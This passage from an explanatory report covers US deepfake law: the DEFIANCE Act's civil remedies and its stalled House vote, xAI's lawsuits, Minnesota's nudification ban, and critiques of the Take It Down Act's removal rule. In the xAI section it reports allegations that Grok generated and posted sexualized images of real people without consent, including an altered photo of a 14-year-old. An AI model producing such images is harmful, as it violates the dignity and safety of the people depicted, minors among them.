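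The bill would cover anyone who knowingly shared a forgery, asked for and received one, or made or kept one intending to share it. The defendant must have known that the person depicted didn't consent, or recklessly ignored that possibility. Someone who made a forgery without meaning to share it could also be liable if they knew that making it was likely to harm the person depicted, or recklessly ignored that risk. The Australian man's colleagues might have had a case under this rule in the United States. The forgery must look real, as under the Take It Down Act, but labelling it as fake would be no defence.

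A successful plaintiff could choose either actual damages, including the defendant's profits, or a fixed $150,000, which rises to $250,000 if the conduct was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. The court could add punitive damages, order the defendant to delete the images, and let the plaintiff use a pseudonym. Plaintiffs would have 10 years to sue after discovering the violation or turning 18, whichever came later.

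None of this helps a victim who can't find out whom to sue. According to the bill's findings, victims may be unable to tell who made an image. Even if she identifies the person, she is unlikely to collect a large award from a classmate with no money.

The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act by unanimous consent on January 13, 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, a copy of the congressional action record. The last action it lists is "Held at the desk", which means the House had received the bill but had not sent it to a committee. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a page tracking members' positions, still showed no House vote on December 2. Of 533 members, it listed eight on record in favour and none against. The site had no quotable position from the rest, so the count is little help in predicting a vote.

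Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, went to the Capitol on November 17 to press for a House vote (CBS News, *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*, 2026). The bill she supports will die unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Lawsuits against xAI

Some of Grok's targets have sued rather than wait for Congress. Ashley St. Clair, a writer and political strategist who has a child with Elon Musk, sued xAI in a New York state court on January 15, 2026. Her complaint alleges that Grok altered a photograph of her fully dressed at 14 to show her in a bikini, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. Other images allegedly showed St. Clair, who is Jewish, as an adult in sexualized positions and in a bikini covered with swastikas. She says she asked publicly and privately for the images to come down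 and that xAI failed to remove them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026).

Her lawyers wrote in C.A. Goldberg's *Filed* (2026) that the case moved to federal court almost immediately. They had published an amended complaint by January 23. That is the last confirmed step, and it is unclear whether a judge has since ruled on any of her claims.

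Her suit is against the company whose software made the pictures, while the criminal part of the Take It Down Act applies to whoever publishes them. With Grok on X, the company and the publisher are hard to separate, because a user typed the request and Grok's account posted the result. The DEFIANCE Act wouldn't clearly settle who is responsible either, because a court would still have to decide whether a company "knowingly produced" an image that its chatbot generated automatically.

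Four other people are suing xAI over Grok images in a proposed class action in San José, California. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that the company wants the case moved to Texas, and that the four are fighting to keep it in California and to remain anonymous.

Minnesota has gone further and banned AI nudification. The state enacted the ban on May 7, 2026, and xAI challenged it nearly three months later, days before it was due to take effect. A judge refused to block the ban while the lawsuit proceeds, partly because of that delay, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). The judge also noted that xAI didn't dispute the state's interest in curbing nudified images. The ban therefore remains in force, but xAI could still win the case.

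### Objections to the 48-hour rule

The removal duty worries some people who don't object to punishing abusers. In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, Miers (2025) agrees that nonconsensual intimate imagery is a serious and gendered harm, but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship".

The Act's wording partly supports that fear. Someone could falsely claim that a lawful picture is a nonconsensual image of them, and the removal rules set no penalty for lying and no procedure for the person who posted it to object. US copyright law, which has a similar system of removal requests, has both. Supporters can reply that requiring a signature and contact details makes false requests riskier to send, and that a victim shouldn't have to win a dispute with her abuser before a platform acts. Both replies are reasonable, but neither is a reason to leave out a way for the poster to object after the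 removal.

Platforms also have a reason to remove too much. The FTC can take action against them for leaving up an image they should have removed, while the Act protects them from liability for removing a lawful one in good faith. A small site with two moderators will probably delete anything doubtful. In 2016, Ohlheiser questioned whether Facebook was ready to judge which raw footage should stay up, and a deadline leaves less time for that judgment. But the duty covers only intimate images, and a platform can restore a picture it removed by mistake, while nobody can recall one that thousands of people have saved. Senator Ted Cruz, who wrote the Act with Senator Amy Klobuchar, argues in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar TAKE IT DOWN Act Leads to Conviction* that big technology companies can no longer turn a blind eye.

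Selective enforcement is a risk because so much depends on the FTC. The agency decides which platforms to pursue and what it means to "reasonably comply", and if it ignores a site, victims can't use the Act to sue the site themselves. An administration could go easy on a friendly company and hard on a critical one. Supporters can point out that accused platforms keep the protections they have in any other FTC case, including access to the courts. Those protections help a platform the agency has singled out, but they don't help victims on a site it ignores.

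A right to sue under the DEFIANCE Act would make victims less dependent on the FTC, but Semblen cites Senator Cynthia Lummis, who said in 2024 that an earlier version of the bill could bring a flood of lawsuits against platforms trying to remove deepfakes. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy group, replies that the bill targets the people who make and spread the images rather than the platforms. Fight for the Future's digital rights campaign, *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, also backs the bill, partly because the group considers the wording specific enough to protect online speech.
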